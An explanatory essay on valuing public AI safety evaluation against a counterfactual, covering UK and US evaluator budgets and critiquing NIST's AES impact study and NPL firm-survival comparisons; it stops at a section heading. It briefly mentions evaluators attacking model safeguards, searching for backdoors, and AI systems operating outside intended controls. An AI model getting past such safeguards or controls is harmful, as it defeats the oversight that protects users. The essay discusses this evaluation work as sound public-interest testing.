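# How to estimate the counterfactual value of public AI safety evaluation work

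## What is public AI evaluation work, and what would its counterfactual value be?

Public AI evaluation is the testing of advanced AI models by government bodies and non-profits for the benefit of the public. A small number of companies (developers) train and release these models, which are general-purpose systems like those behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers also test their own models, while public evaluators test them from outside the company. Public evaluators look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or advising on how to make chemical weapons, and check whether the safeguards around those abilities hold. Britain set up the first state institute for this work in November 2023, and US legislators are now debating how much to spend on their own.

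The counterfactual value of public AI evaluation work is the difference between the world as it turned out and the world as it would have been if nobody had done the work. Economists call that second, unobserved world the counterfactual. The value can be much smaller than an evaluator's list of discovered flaws suggests, because developers might have found many of them anyway. It can also be far larger, if one finding prevented a catastrophe.

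### What public evaluators do

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several evaluation methods. In the quickest, a program asks the model a set of questions and a second model grades the answers using guides that experts wrote. Other tests have the model act as an agent, using software tools to complete tasks with several steps. In a common exercise, evaluators hide a "flag" in a target computer system and score the model on whether it reaches it. Specialists also test the model directly, either by probing a set scenario or by starting from a broad goal and seeing how far the model can get. The slowest method, the uplift study, measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help than with existing tools such as internet search. An uplift study is itself a small counterfactual estimate, but it estimates what the model adds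 to a would-be attacker's abilities, not what the evaluator adds to public safety.

Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get past the refusals and filters a developer has built in. They then tell the developer which attacks worked so it can fix the gaps.

Testing time is short, especially before a release. The institute planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and to test manually only if the results were worrying. Manual testing takes one to two weeks, or several weeks with full expert attack and uplift studies. A dangerous model that passed the automated tests might never reach the more thorough ones, which the institute listed as an open problem. It also acknowledged that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out everything a determined user could get from a model.

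Some of the AI Security Institute's output reaches people who have no part in the testing. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, the institute's then director and its chief technology officer, reports that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first twelve months, and that other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect, its free testing software. In a recent comparison of hacking skills, the institute found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For anyone defending a network, the gap is roughly the time between a new hacking skill appearing in a closed model with safeguards and the same skill becoming available without them.

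Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model, and that it cannot release every result because some of the material is sensitive. A test therefore lowers risk only if somebody, usually the developer, acts on the result.

### The evaluators and their budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), says it has more than 100 technical staff and gets access to leading models before their release. Its budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to keep operations at their current level. A year later HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put that at $161 million, a rate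 at which £60 million is about $80 million. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, listed the £120 million beside a separate £40 million for a unit that will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The £40 million pays for a different service, so it is not part of the cost of the institute's testing.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre's official NIST page lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models, including a search for hidden backdoors. The centre also writes guidance, and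 NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure uplift. Measuring uplift is the method closest to real harm, but it has no agreed form yet.

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports. The one-eighth figure is consistent with Britain's planned budget of £60 million a year. If Britain spread the new £120 million over the three financial years from 2027/28, its annual budget would rise to £100 million, about thirteen times CAISSI's.

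Non-profits work alongside the state bodies. The best known is METR, a Californian group that relies on donations. Among other things, it measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish unaided.

Congress has not settled how much funding the American centre should get. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a June 2026 committee session on a bill to put the centre into law with $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, again because nobody yet knew the right number.

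Both government budgets pay for more than testing. The British institute is giving out more than £15 million in research grants, and CAISI's duties include resisting foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. An analyst who compared the benefits of testing with the whole budget would overestimate what testing costs.

### Measuring value against a counterfactual

Suppose, with invented figures, that a public evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes the flaw. It would have cost the model's users $30 million if it had never been fixed. If the developer's own staff would have found it a month later, after $5 million of damage, the counterfactual value of the test is $5 million. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the programme. If an evaluator reports ten flaws and the developer would have found six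 of them just as soon, the other four are additional.

Attribution is the share of an outcome that an analyst credits to one programme among several causes. If British and American testers found the flaw together, an analyst might credit each with half of the $5 million. This split is a convention and can differ from the counterfactual value. If either team could have found the flaw alone, closing one would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual value of zero given the other, while closing both would have lost the $5 million. The two governments have run joint tests, as Ilott and Leung reported, so a finance ministry deciding whether to fund its own evaluator could face this problem.

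Most of what public evaluators look for has never happened, and the benefit of looking is a change in the odds. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size: a 2% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster is an expected loss of $200 million a year. If p₀ is the yearly probability without the public evaluator (the baseline risk), p₁ the probability with it, and L the size of the loss, then

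annual benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L.

A programme that cut the chance from 2% to 1.4% would be worth 0.006 × $10 billion, or $60 million a year.

Costs and benefits fall in different years, so economists discount them to a common date. The present value of a future sum is what it is worth today. At a discount rate of 3%, $103 due in a year has a present value of $100. The House bill's $20 million a year for six years totals $120 million, but its present value at that rate is about $112 million if the first payment comes now. The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of benefits divided by the present value of costs. Six years of the $60 million benefit have a present value of about $335 million, which gives a ratio of 3.

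DSIT estimated that each pound of public research and development generates £8 of net benefits in the long run. Net benefits are what remains after subtracting costs, so if the public pound is the only cost subtracted, the benefit-cost ratio is 9. Multiplying the institute's £60 million by eight gives £480 million a year, which is not a sound estimate of the institute's value. The £8 is an average over a whole research portfolio, much of which produces its benefits through products and productivity, and it doesn't show whether testing AI models makes a disaster less likely.

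### The value of the next dollar

A ratio for a whole programme helps in deciding whether to have the programme at all. Obernolte's committee was deciding whether to increase funding from $10 million to $20 million or to $100 million, so the relevant figure is what the added money buys. The table continues the invented example.

| Annual budget | Expected loss avoided per year | Benefit per dollar, whole programme | Benefit per dollar of the added money |
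|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $45m | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| $20m | $60m | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| $100m | $120m | 1.2 | 0.75 |

At $100 million, the programme as a whole returns 1.2 times its cost, but the last $80 million does not return more than it costs. A legislator who looked only at the overall ratio would approve the full $100 million.

The table assumes that each extra dollar buys less than the one before, because the testers do the most useful work first. That may be wrong for a very small evaluator. Expert attacks and uplift studies take staff and weeks of work, so a centre that can afford only automated question sets may get little from its first few million dollars and much more from the next few. The return also depends on what others spend. A second team running the same tests on the same model adds less than the first did, but work that only one government can do, such as tests that use its own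 secret intelligence, keeps its value however much foreign institutes spend. Nobody has published an estimate of how CAISSI's returns change with its budget, and without one the choice between $20 million and $100 million is a matter of judgement.

### Why developers may test too little

Public testing is worth paying for mainly if developers would not do the right amount themselves, and economists have a standard argument for why they may not. A test result is close to what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep the benefit from people who have not paid. When a tester finds a hole in a safeguard and the developer closes it, everyone whom an attacker might have reached through that hole is safer, but the tester cannot charge them all for the benefit. This holds even for results that governments keep secret, because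 the fix also protects people who never see the report.

The developer weighs only its own losses. Suppose a $3 million test would lower the chance of a $1 billion harm by one percentage point, and $100 million of that harm would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. The test would reduce society's expected loss by $10 million but the developer's by only $1 million, so a developer that considered only its profits would skip it.

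How far this argument applies depends on the developer's share of the harm. In the example, the test is worth its cost to the developer once that share passes 30%, and the share may well be higher for everyday faults that drive customers away. Developers do test a great deal, and some invite public evaluators in. The argument is stronger for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and other people bear the rest. Public testing could also displace private testing, if a developer trims its own programme because it expects a government to do the work. Counting public tests would then overstate their additionality.

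Even a developer that tests thoroughly might have no good way to convince outsiders that it has. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), points out that nobody relies on carmakers' word for crash safety, while claims about AI safety rest "entirely" on tests by the developers or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because government bodies in London and Washington also run tests, but those tests depend on the developers' consent too.

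### Years without a catastrophe

Crash testing is easier for economists to study than AI evaluation because road deaths are common enough to count. The catastrophes that worry AI evaluators are too rare for that, and a year without one is only weak evidence that evaluation works. In the invented example, the probability of a year without disaster is 98% if the public evaluator achieves nothing and 98.6% if it works as hoped. Someone who begins the year 50% confident that the evaluator works should be 50.2% confident after a year without disaster. Ten such years in a row would raise their confidence to about 51.5%.

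By the same arithmetic, one disaster would lower someone's confidence in the testing from 50% to about 41%. That is a bigger shift than ten quiet years could produce in the other direction, but it is far from showing that the testing was worthless.

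## How do retrospective studies put money on a standard or a measurement programme?

Economists who value a standard or a measurement programme can usually ask the companies that use it what they spend now and what they think they would have spent without it. This gives them more evidence than a period without incidents would. NIST has commissioned such studies since the 1990s. It had completed 30 in about ten years when Tassey (2003) wrote, in *Methods for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Government R&D*, that there was still no generally accepted way to do one.

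### Old technology or private replacement

The older of NIST's two main methods comes from the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1958 estimated the return on public research into hybrid corn. Link and Scott (2012), in *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*, describe its simplest form. An innovation lowers the cost of making a product, competition brings the price down to the new cost, and buyers gain. Economists measure the gain as a rise in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, added up over all purchases. The analyst then divides the gain by total government and industry spending on the innovation.

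Suppose, with invented figures, that a public laboratory develops a better way to calibrate a sensor. The laboratory spends $4 million, and manufacturers spend $1 million helping it. The cost of making a sensor falls from $10 to $8, and sales rise from 10 million to 12 million. For simplicity, the gain lasts one year. Buyers save $2 on each of the 10 million sensors they would have bought anyway, for a total of $20 million. If demand follows a straight line, the extra 2 million sensors are worth an average of $1 more to their buyers than the price, which adds $2 million. The total benefit is $22 million and the total cost is $5 million, so the benefit-cost ratio is 4.4.

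This calculation assumes that sensors would still cost $10 if the laboratory had not done the work. Link and Scott think that is often the wrong comparison, perhaps even for hybrid corn. If seed companies would have developed the corn themselves, farmers would have had it either way, and the public programme saved only the money the companies would have spent. Link and Scott therefore measure the benefit as what private firms would have spent trying to replace the public work, plus the value that would have been lost because the replacement was worse.

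In the sensor example the answer depends on how good that replacement is.

| What industry would have done without the laboratory | Benefit of the laboratory's work | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $22m | 4.4 |
| Spent $6m on a method that cuts the cost of a sensor to $9 | $6m + $11.5m = $17.5m | 3.5 |
| Spent $7m on an equally good method | $7m | 1.4 |

The $11.5 million is the surplus that buyers would have lost by paying $9 instead of $8. If industry would have done nothing, the two methods agree. In general they differ by the net worth of the replacement:

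Link–Scott benefit = Griliches benefit − (surplus from the replacement − cost of the replacement).

The Link–Scott benefit is smaller when the private replacement would have been worth having, but it can also be larger. If rival firms had duplicated one another's research and spent a total of $15 million to reach the $9 sensor, the laboratory would have saved society that $15 million as well as the $11.5 million, a total of $26.5 million. A standard can produce such savings because it spares many companies from solving the same problem separately.

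Griliches asked whether an innovation was worth its cost, while Link and Scott ask whether it was better for the public sector to do the work than to leave it to industry. Someone valuing a public AI evaluator would want the Link–Scott comparison, since developers already run tests and would probably run some more if the evaluator closed. That comparison is harder to make because the analyst has to interview the people who would have had to replace the public work, and nobody can check their answers against events.

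### A history without the encryption standard

*The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), which NIST commissioned to study its own encryption standard, is the best-documented recent example. Scott is the economist mentioned earlier. The study is useful here because encryption, like AI evaluation, is meant to prevent harm, and part of its value comes from attacks that fail.

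Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 1977, the US government's standard encryption method, or cipher, was the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its keys were short enough for fast computers to try them all, and in 1999 a team using almost 100,000 linked PCs found a key in just over 22 hours. By then, NIST had opened an international competition for a successor. It received 21 entries, chose one by two Belgian cryptographers, and published it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), free for anyone to use. In the meantime, it advised agencies to use Triple DES, which applies the old cipher three times and is much slower.

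NIST also runs a validation programme in which approved laboratories check that products carry out the encryption correctly. Federal agencies may use only products that pass. Leech and colleagues treated this testing as part of the AES programme and counted both its benefits and NIST's share of its costs.

Valuing the programme required imagining the same two decades without it. In that scenario, at least five ciphers compete from 1997 until about 2005. Different industries and countries adopt different ones, and organisations that exchange data have to support several at once. Eventually the market moves towards something like Camellia, a cipher similar in design to AES that two Japanese companies published in 2000 and the International Organization for Standardization accepted in 2005.

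This is a Link–Scott history because industry does find a replacement, but a later and less effective one. Leech and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in it. Some American experts told them that Camellia would never have existed without NIST's competition. Others thought that none of the competition's entries would have appeared, and that companies would have fallen back on older ciphers already on the market. In either case, the date at which the imagined market stabilises is a guess.

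Of 106 answers to the study's survey about what would have happened, 75 described fragmentation by industry or application, and 20 said that industry would have settled on one alternative. These answers broadly support the account of a split, but they don't show how long it would have lasted.

### Seven avoided costs and a survey

Leech and colleagues identified seven kinds of cost that people had avoided because of AES, and asked users and suppliers of encryption to estimate them. The survey ran for six weeks in early 2018 and drew 169 responses. Only 74 contained enough figures to estimate any benefit directly. Of these, 33 came from private users, 4 from public bodies and 37 from the supply side, which included a few academics and testing consultants. Most of these 74 respondents could estimate only some of the seven kinds of cost.

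| Avoided cost | What respondents estimated | Answers priced |
|---|---|---|
| Slower processing | How much bigger the encryption budget would need to be | 24 users |
| Running several ciphers | Extra computing time, or extra testing of products | 16 users, 30 suppliers |
| Breaches | Past breaches, and how they would rise with more ciphers | Not published |
| Choosing products | Extra staff to search for and test products before buying | 21 users |
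| Writing industry standards | Extra hours for the experts on standards committees | 19 users, 17 suppliers |
| Lost sales | Revenue lost to delayed standards, or slower growth abroad | 10 suppliers for delays, 15 for growth |
| Lower-quality products | What buyers pay for validation, and the work of fixing flaws it finds | 26 suppliers for price, 27 for flaws |

Some of these estimates are easier to believe than others. A manager who runs a data centre can probably say how much more computing a slower cipher would need. Even there, private users compared AES with the strong alternative they thought they would have chosen (the Link–Scott comparison), while public bodies compared it with DES or Triple DES (the Griliches comparison). Only four of the 74 are public bodies, so the inconsistency probably has little effect on the total.

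The entries for lost sales are more doubtful, because one supplier's loss is a loss to society only if no other supplier makes up the sales. If a supplier said that a late standard would have cost it $1 million a month in revenue, Leech and colleagues counted $1 million of lost profit for each month of delay, assuming that its costs would have stayed the same. But customers who could not buy the product might have bought a competitor's, or bought it later. Link and Scott themselves warn that one producer may have gained at another's expense.

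The respondents also had reasons to think well of the standard. Half worked on the supply side, and many of those sold products built on it. The survey's introduction said that NIST valued these studies "because they demonstrate the effectiveness of its programs". None of this makes the answers false, but a company that had seen little benefit had less reason to spend the officially estimated 35 minutes filling in the survey to say so.

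### Pricing the breaches that did not happen

Avoided breaches come closest to the harms that AI evaluators hope to prevent, so it is worth following the calculation through.

Of 36 private users who responded, 29 agreed that more encryption networks (groups of systems that all use the same cipher) make systems more complex and, all else equal, raise the risk of a breach. When asked how breaches would rise, 24 of 27 chose either a straight line or an exponential curve. From 2013 to 2017, respondents reported to the authorities an average of two breaches due to malware or hacking, though slightly under half reported none.

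Leech and colleagues used a straight line because nobody could say how steep an exponential curve would be. They also assumed that without AES each organisation would have had to deal with only one more network. They took the average cost of a breach for US companies from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that published yearly estimates. The institute's figures covered 2006 to 2016, so Leech and colleagues extended the trend to 2003 to 2005 and 2017. They then multiplied the extra breaches by the average cost to get the loss that AES had avoided each year.

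A company that reported two breaches in five years averaged 0.4 a year. Leech and colleagues do not give the slope of their line, and a single reported number determines it only if breaches are proportional to the number of networks. A second network would then double the breaches, so the company avoids 0.4 a year by not having one. If a breach costs $5 million on average, a figure invented for this example, AES saves the company $2 million a year.

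The survey asked for the "average number of breach notifications" in the past five years, which a respondent could read as a total or as a yearly average. Leech and colleagues treat the answers as five-year totals when discussing the results, but as yearly averages when describing the method. The published account does not show which the calculation used. If it used a five-year total as a yearly figure, the saving in the example would be $10 million a year instead of $2 million.

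The assumption that organisations start with one network is also questionable. NIST continued to approve Triple DES alongside AES, and the average private user did not finish moving to AES until 2014, so many organisations must have been running two ciphers already. If breaches rise in proportion to the number of ciphers, adding a third would raise these organisations' breaches by half, and the benefit of avoiding it would be half of that estimated by assuming breaches double.

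The larger difficulty is that the link between ciphers and breaches rests on opinion. The survey counted all breaches due to malware or hacking, many of which have nothing to do with the strength or number of ciphers. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password sees the data after the system has decrypted it. Leech and colleagues could have compared breach rates at organisations with one cipher and with several, although 33 private users would have been too few to show much. Instead, they rely on a majority of security managers agreeing that complexity is dangerous, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect but poor evidence that a second cipher doubles the risk of a breach.

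The published results give only yearly totals across all categories, so a sceptical reader can't take the breaches out and see what remains.

### Twenty-nine to one, and how long the gap would have lasted

The 74 respondents' combined benefits rise from $1.8 million for 1998 to $399 million for 2017, in 2017 dollars. Leech and colleagues discounted them at 7% a year, the rate the White House budget office prescribes for public investments, which gave a total value of $875 million in 1996, when NIST began planning. NIST's spending averaged about $2.6 million a year and, discounted the same way, came to $30.6 million. The ratio is 28.6, which they round to 29 to 1, compared with a median of 11 in earlier NIST studies.

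This figure is conservative in one respect. It compares the benefits to 74 respondents with everything NIST spent, and leaves out the benefits to all other users. If the survey answers are right, the true ratio must be higher.

The estimate based on the survey answers, however, depends on how long the imagined disorder lasts. Only $106 million of the $875 million comes from the years up to 2005, when a substitute was assumed to be gaining acceptance. If that substitute had then worked as well as AES, the later benefits would disappear and the ratio would fall to about 3.5, or to about 5.4 if NIST's spending were also counted only up to 2005.

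Leech and colleagues expected some of the trouble to continue after 2005, and they may be right, since organisations are slow to replace encryption, as the long life of Triple DES shows. But the benefits in their estimate grow almost sixfold between 2005 and 2017, as more organisations adopt AES and encrypt more data, rather than fading as the substitute spreads. This is partly because they asked people to imagine 2017 itself without AES, which left the split in place twenty years after it began.

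Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who helped design Twofish, raised a similar objection in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* in 2019. Twofish was one of the competition's five finalists and the alternative that survey respondents named most often. Schneier doubted that the benefits ran into billions of dollars, because cryptographers would have produced other replacements for Triple DES and people would have used them. He still agreed that a single trusted cipher is worth vastly more than it costs. These views are consistent because a trusted standard can be enormously valuable even if having NIST supply it, instead of somebody else a few years later, adds much less value.

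### From 74 respondents to the whole economy

The other 95 respondents described their organisations but gave no usable figures. Leech and colleagues estimated these organisations' benefits with a regression, a statistical model that here predicted benefit from an organisation's industry and its role as a user, producer or adviser. They fitted the model to the 74 respondents with usable figures and applied it to the 95. The total benefit for all 169 was $8.9 billion at 2017 values, with 7% interest on past years. NIST's costs on the same basis were $127 million, so the ratio of benefits to costs rose to 70 to 1.

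At 2017 values, the original 74 organisations account for about $3.6 billion of this, an average of $49 million each, and the other 95 account for $5.3 billion, an average of about $56 million. The method therefore assigned larger average benefits to the organisations that supplied no usable figures than to those that did. Differences in industry and role could explain this. But some respondents may have left the questions blank because they had nothing to report, and the method assigns them the same benefit as similar organisations that did. The model also fits the data loosely, explaining 38% of the variation in benefits with 13 variables and 74 observations.

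The final, much larger step extrapolates from the respondents to whole sectors. For each of the seven sectors in which at least ten respondents operated, Leech and colleagues calculated the respondents' share of the sector's employees, then divided the respondents' benefits by that share. If respondents with a tenth of a sector's workers had gained $1 billion, the estimate for the whole sector would be $10 billion.

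| Sector | Respondents | Share of sector's employment | Respondents' benefit | Estimate for the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 47 | 58% | $1.09bn | $1.9bn |
| Manufacturing | 45 | 14% | $0.91bn | $6.3bn |
| Finance and insurance | 42 | 9.3% | $2.69bn | $29.0bn |
| Professional and technical services | 41 | 4.5% | $2.03bn | $45.6bn |
| Public administration | 16 | 1.9% | $0.38bn | $20.1bn |
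| Health care and social assistance | 13 | 0.45% | $0.56bn | $124.4bn |
| Education | 12 | 0.37% | $0.09bn | $23.4bn |

Some organisations work in several sectors, so the respondents counted by sector add up to more than 169. The estimates sum to $250.6 billion, and dividing by NIST's $127 million gives a ratio of 1,976 to 1.

Half of the $250 billion comes from 13 respondents in health care, whose figures the method multiplies by 224. The information sector, where the survey reached more than half the workforce, contributes less than 1%. If the survey had reached one more health organisation, with 90,000 employees and no benefit from AES, the health care estimate would have halved, cutting the total by $62 billion.

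Employment is a strange basis for scaling up the benefits of encryption. The health-care respondents' benefits come to about $6,200 per employee, compared with $670 in the information sector. The method applies the $6,200 figure to 20 million workers, including those in small clinics and care homes that hold far less data than a large hospital group. Leech and colleagues recruited respondents largely through cybersecurity associations and from the list of companies with validated products, so the sample probably over-represents organisations that use encryption heavily.

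Suppliers distort the estimate in a different way. Some manufacturers in the sample made encryption products, and their benefits included extra sales and the premium customers paid for validation. Scaling these benefits up by employment treats food and furniture makers as if they sold encryption too. It also risks counting some benefits twice, first when a supplier reports what customers will pay for a tested product and again when the customers report what they save on checking products themselves.

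The $250 billion is also partly interest. Leech and colleagues compounded each year's benefit at 7% until 2017. For the 74 respondents, whose yearly figures they published, this turned $2.6 billion of benefits into $3.6 billion. If benefits across the economy followed the same timing, about $70 billion of the total would be interest. This does not change the ratio of benefits to costs, because they compounded the costs too, but it matters to anyone who reads the $250 billion as money that American organisations saved.

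### What the users paid

Every ratio in the study has only NIST's spending in the denominator, which leaves out what organisations paid for new equipment, software and training when they moved to AES. The survey covered these costs only with yes-or-no questions, so it did not collect amounts. Private users were divided over whether the costs of switching had been significant, but more than three-quarters said the move had required substantial hardware or software upgrades.

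Link and Scott count what industry spends to support a NIST programme as part of the programme's cost. Leech and colleagues reply in a footnote that including other social costs, such as the National Security Agency's help in analysing the candidate ciphers, would leave the overall picture essentially unchanged. That is plausible for the agency's help, which one estimate put at 13 person-years, but less obvious for users' costs. When banks made the earlier, simpler move from DES to Triple DES, upgrading a cash machine cost between $700 and $2,000. The United States had about 200,000 machines in 1997, so upgrading all of them would have cost that one industry $140 million to $400 million.

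The cost to subtract is only the difference between what users paid to switch to AES and what they would have paid without it. DES was failing, so its users would have had to switch to something else anyway, and in a fragmented market some might have switched twice. The difference could be positive or negative, and the study cannot show which because nobody collected the amounts.

The cost of validation is a clearer omission. NIST's validation programme issued certificates for 2,521 products containing AES between 2002 and 2017, and industry participants estimated that each one cost $50,000 to $100,000 to obtain. That comes to $126 million to $252 million before discounting, compared with the $58 million NIST spent in total over 22 years. Most certificates cover several ciphers, so only part of this cost belongs to AES, and only some of the companies that paid it are among the 74. Even so,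 the study includes what customers will pay for validated products but leaves out most of what it cost to validate them.

Leech and colleagues counted the cost of correcting errors as a benefit, without also subtracting it as a cost. They based the figure on the hours producers reported spending to correct errors that validation had found or confirmed. They reasoned that a company would otherwise have had to fix the errors later, and that a correction must be worth at least what the company spends on it. But if a company pays $100,000 for a correction worth $100,000, it gains nothing, and they would still record a benefit of $100,000.

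How much this matters depends on the ratio. For the 74 respondents, another $57 million of costs at 1996 values would lower the ratio from 29 to 10, and it would take $844 million to lower it to 1, so the programme would probably still look worthwhile. The ratio of 1,976 has a more basic flaw, because it compares the savings from AES at every hospital and bank in the country with the expenses of a single agency.

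### Why the authors call the result conservative

Leech and colleagues describe even the $250 billion as a lower bound, and NIST called it a minimum in the headline of its announcement. The main reason is how much the estimates leave out. They exclude sectors with fewer than ten respondents, although organisations there also use AES. Many respondents said they had benefited in ways they could not put a dollar value on, sometimes because the information was confidential and sometimes because encryption came built into a product with no separate price. Thirty suppliers gave the prices of their encryption products but not the number of paying customers, so the estimates miss much of what those customers gained.

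They also chose the lower figure when an answer could be read in more than one way. Many respondents expected breaches and the trouble of running several ciphers to increase exponentially, but the calculation assumed a linear increase. Many also expected several additional ciphers, but the calculation included only one.

These are sound reasons to think that particular entries are too low, but they do not make the total a minimum, because other choices push it up. The most important assumption, that the market would still have been divided in 2017, is not cautious. Using a straight line is cautious only if a second cipher causes many more breaches. Leaving out the smaller sectors removes little, because 13 respondents in health care supply half of the total.

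In an appendix, Leech and colleagues write that their results are "subject to great uncertainty" and that the benefits they priced could be much lower or much higher. They did not calculate a range because most of the uncertainty comes from the 74 sets of answers, and they saw no sensible way to measure it. NIST's announcement gave the ratios of 29 to 1 and 1,976 to 1 without mentioning the uncertainty.

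## Where do these studies overstate value, and what do they miss?

The encryption study is one of a long series. NIST (2009, later updated) lists 16 economic studies from 2000 to 2011, with an average benefit-cost ratio of 47 to 1. NIST chose the projects because they seemed to have affected industry, and it acknowledges that the choice was not random, so the average may not represent NIST's work as a whole.

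The average is also a poor guide to a typical project.

| Project | Year of study | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control, second study | 2010 | 249 |
| Reference material for sulphur in fossil fuels | 2000 | 113 |
| Role-based access control, first study | 2001 | 109 |
| Data encryption standards | 2001 | 102 |
| Fire simulation software | 2001 | 101 |
| The other eleven projects | 2000–2010 | 4 to 21, average 7.5 |

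The 16 ratios have a median of 8.5 and add up to 757. The top five account for 674 of that total, or 89%. Two of those five are for the same technology, role-based access control, which grants computer permissions according to a person's job. Dropping the first study of this technology would lower the average to 43, and dropping the second instead would lower it to 34.

Four of the five concern computer security or fire, which are closer to AI evaluation than most subjects on the list. Protection may be unusually valuable. Savings from harm that never happened may also be harder to check, as with the breaches in the encryption study.

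Averaging benefit-cost ratios would mislead even if NIST had studied every project, because a small project counts as much as a large one. Suppose one project costs $1 million and returns $100 million, while another costs $19 million and returns $95 million. Their ratios are 100 and 5, which average 52.5, but together they return $195 million on $20 million, a ratio of 9.75.

How the projects were selected can matter more. If the 16 projects were the best of 160 that each cost the same, and the other 144 returned twice their cost, the benefit-cost ratio for all 160 would be 6.5 instead of 47.

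An analyst can still make sound use of hand-picked successes by adding up their benefits and dividing by the cost of the whole programme, including the failures. If all projects cost the same, the 16 projects in NIST's list returned enough to pay for 757. This method counts every unstudied project as worthless, so the estimate is conservative as long as the benefits of the studied projects are right. But the result depends heavily on five of the studies. If their benefit-cost ratios were ten times too high, the 16 projects would have paid for only about 150.

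### Comparing users with similar firms

Evaluators can rely less on what users say by comparing what happened to them with what happened to similar firms that did not use the programme. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards and sells calibration and research services, has published several such comparisons. Nayak, Olakojo and King (2023), in *NMS Support for Innovation and Business Outcomes*, summarise one by the consultancy Belmana, covering 175 firms that regularly used NPL or the smaller laboratories in the same public network.

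Belmana estimated how likely each firm in a national database was to use the laboratories, based on its size, age, location, broad sector, research activity and past contact with them. It then paired each regular user with the non-user whose estimated likelihood was closest. Over seven years, 4% of the 175 regular users closed (7 firms), compared with 12% of the 175 matched firms (21 firms).

Some of this gap may come from the definition of a regular user, which Nayak and colleagues describe in two ways. Under the first, a firm needed support in more than 85% of the years from 2009 to 2015, or at least six of the seven, so a firm that closed in 2011 could not have qualified. The second counts only the years in which the firm appeared in the data, so a firm that closed early could qualify. Even then, a failing firm would probably stop paying for calibration before it closed, and so drop out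 of the group. Among firms that used the laboratories only sometimes, 11% closed, almost the same rate as among the matched non-users.

A later study shows the same problem more clearly. Olakojo (2025), in *Impact of Innovation Support Delivered through the National Measurement Programme on Business Outcomes*, found that none of NPL's regularly supported firms closed between 2012 and 2021, against 14.8% of the matched group. To count as regularly supported, a firm had to receive support in at least five years out of six, and Olakojo explains that none closed because only active firms could qualify. The statistical model he uses to confirm the effect covers 3,527 firms but only four closures, which is hard to reconcile with a closure rate of 14.8%.

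Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, and it can produce a large gap in closure rates even when the support has no effect. Suppose there are 1,000 identical firms, of which 2% close each year whether or not they get support. Two hundred of them buy calibration every year, and a firm counts as a regular user after five years. About 181 of the 200 last that long, and 17 of those close in the next five years. Over the full ten years, 146 of the 800 non-users close. The closure rates are just under 10% for regular users and 18% for non-users. A study can avoid this bias by comparing only firms that were still open when the regular users qualified, and counting closures from then on.

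*A Summary of the Evidence for the Economic Impact from the NMS* (Qureshi, Olokesusi and King, 2026) still presents better survival as a benefit of the laboratories, citing yearly closure rates of 0.6% for regular users and about 2% for the matched group.

Better timing would not correct for differences between firms that the data do not record. Two firms of the same size and age, in the same sector, can have very different managers. A firm developing a promising product may buy precise measurements because of that product, and later grow because of it. Belmana also compared each firm's growth before and after support, which removes the effect of fixed differences between firms, such as a good location, but not the effect of a new product that arrives at the same time as the support.

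Nayak and colleagues suggest that the supported and unsupported firms may not be as similar as they seem, because if support is so valuable, it is unclear why similar firms would go without it. Belmana matched firms on broad sectors, so it could have paired an aerospace manufacturer with a drug maker that had little use for the laboratories. The comparison would then also reflect other changes in aerospace and pharmaceuticals during those years.

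Matching within narrow industries would create a different problem, because the paired firms might be rivals. Suppose two competitors employ 100 people each, and support helps one win customers from the other. If ten jobs move with the customers, the firms end up with 110 and 90 employees. The comparison shows a gain of 20 jobs, although total employment hasn't changed.

Belmana may also overstate the effect on employment. The average regular user grew its workforce by about 23% between 2009 and 2013 and the average matched firm by 5%, so Belmana treated about 80% of the users' growth as additional. It applied that share to all the employment that the 175 firms added. But their combined workforce grew by only 8%, because the large firms that employed most of the people grew more slowly than the small ones. If the large firms would have grown by 5% without support, like the average matched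 firm, only about a third of their growth would be additional.

### From growth rates to pounds

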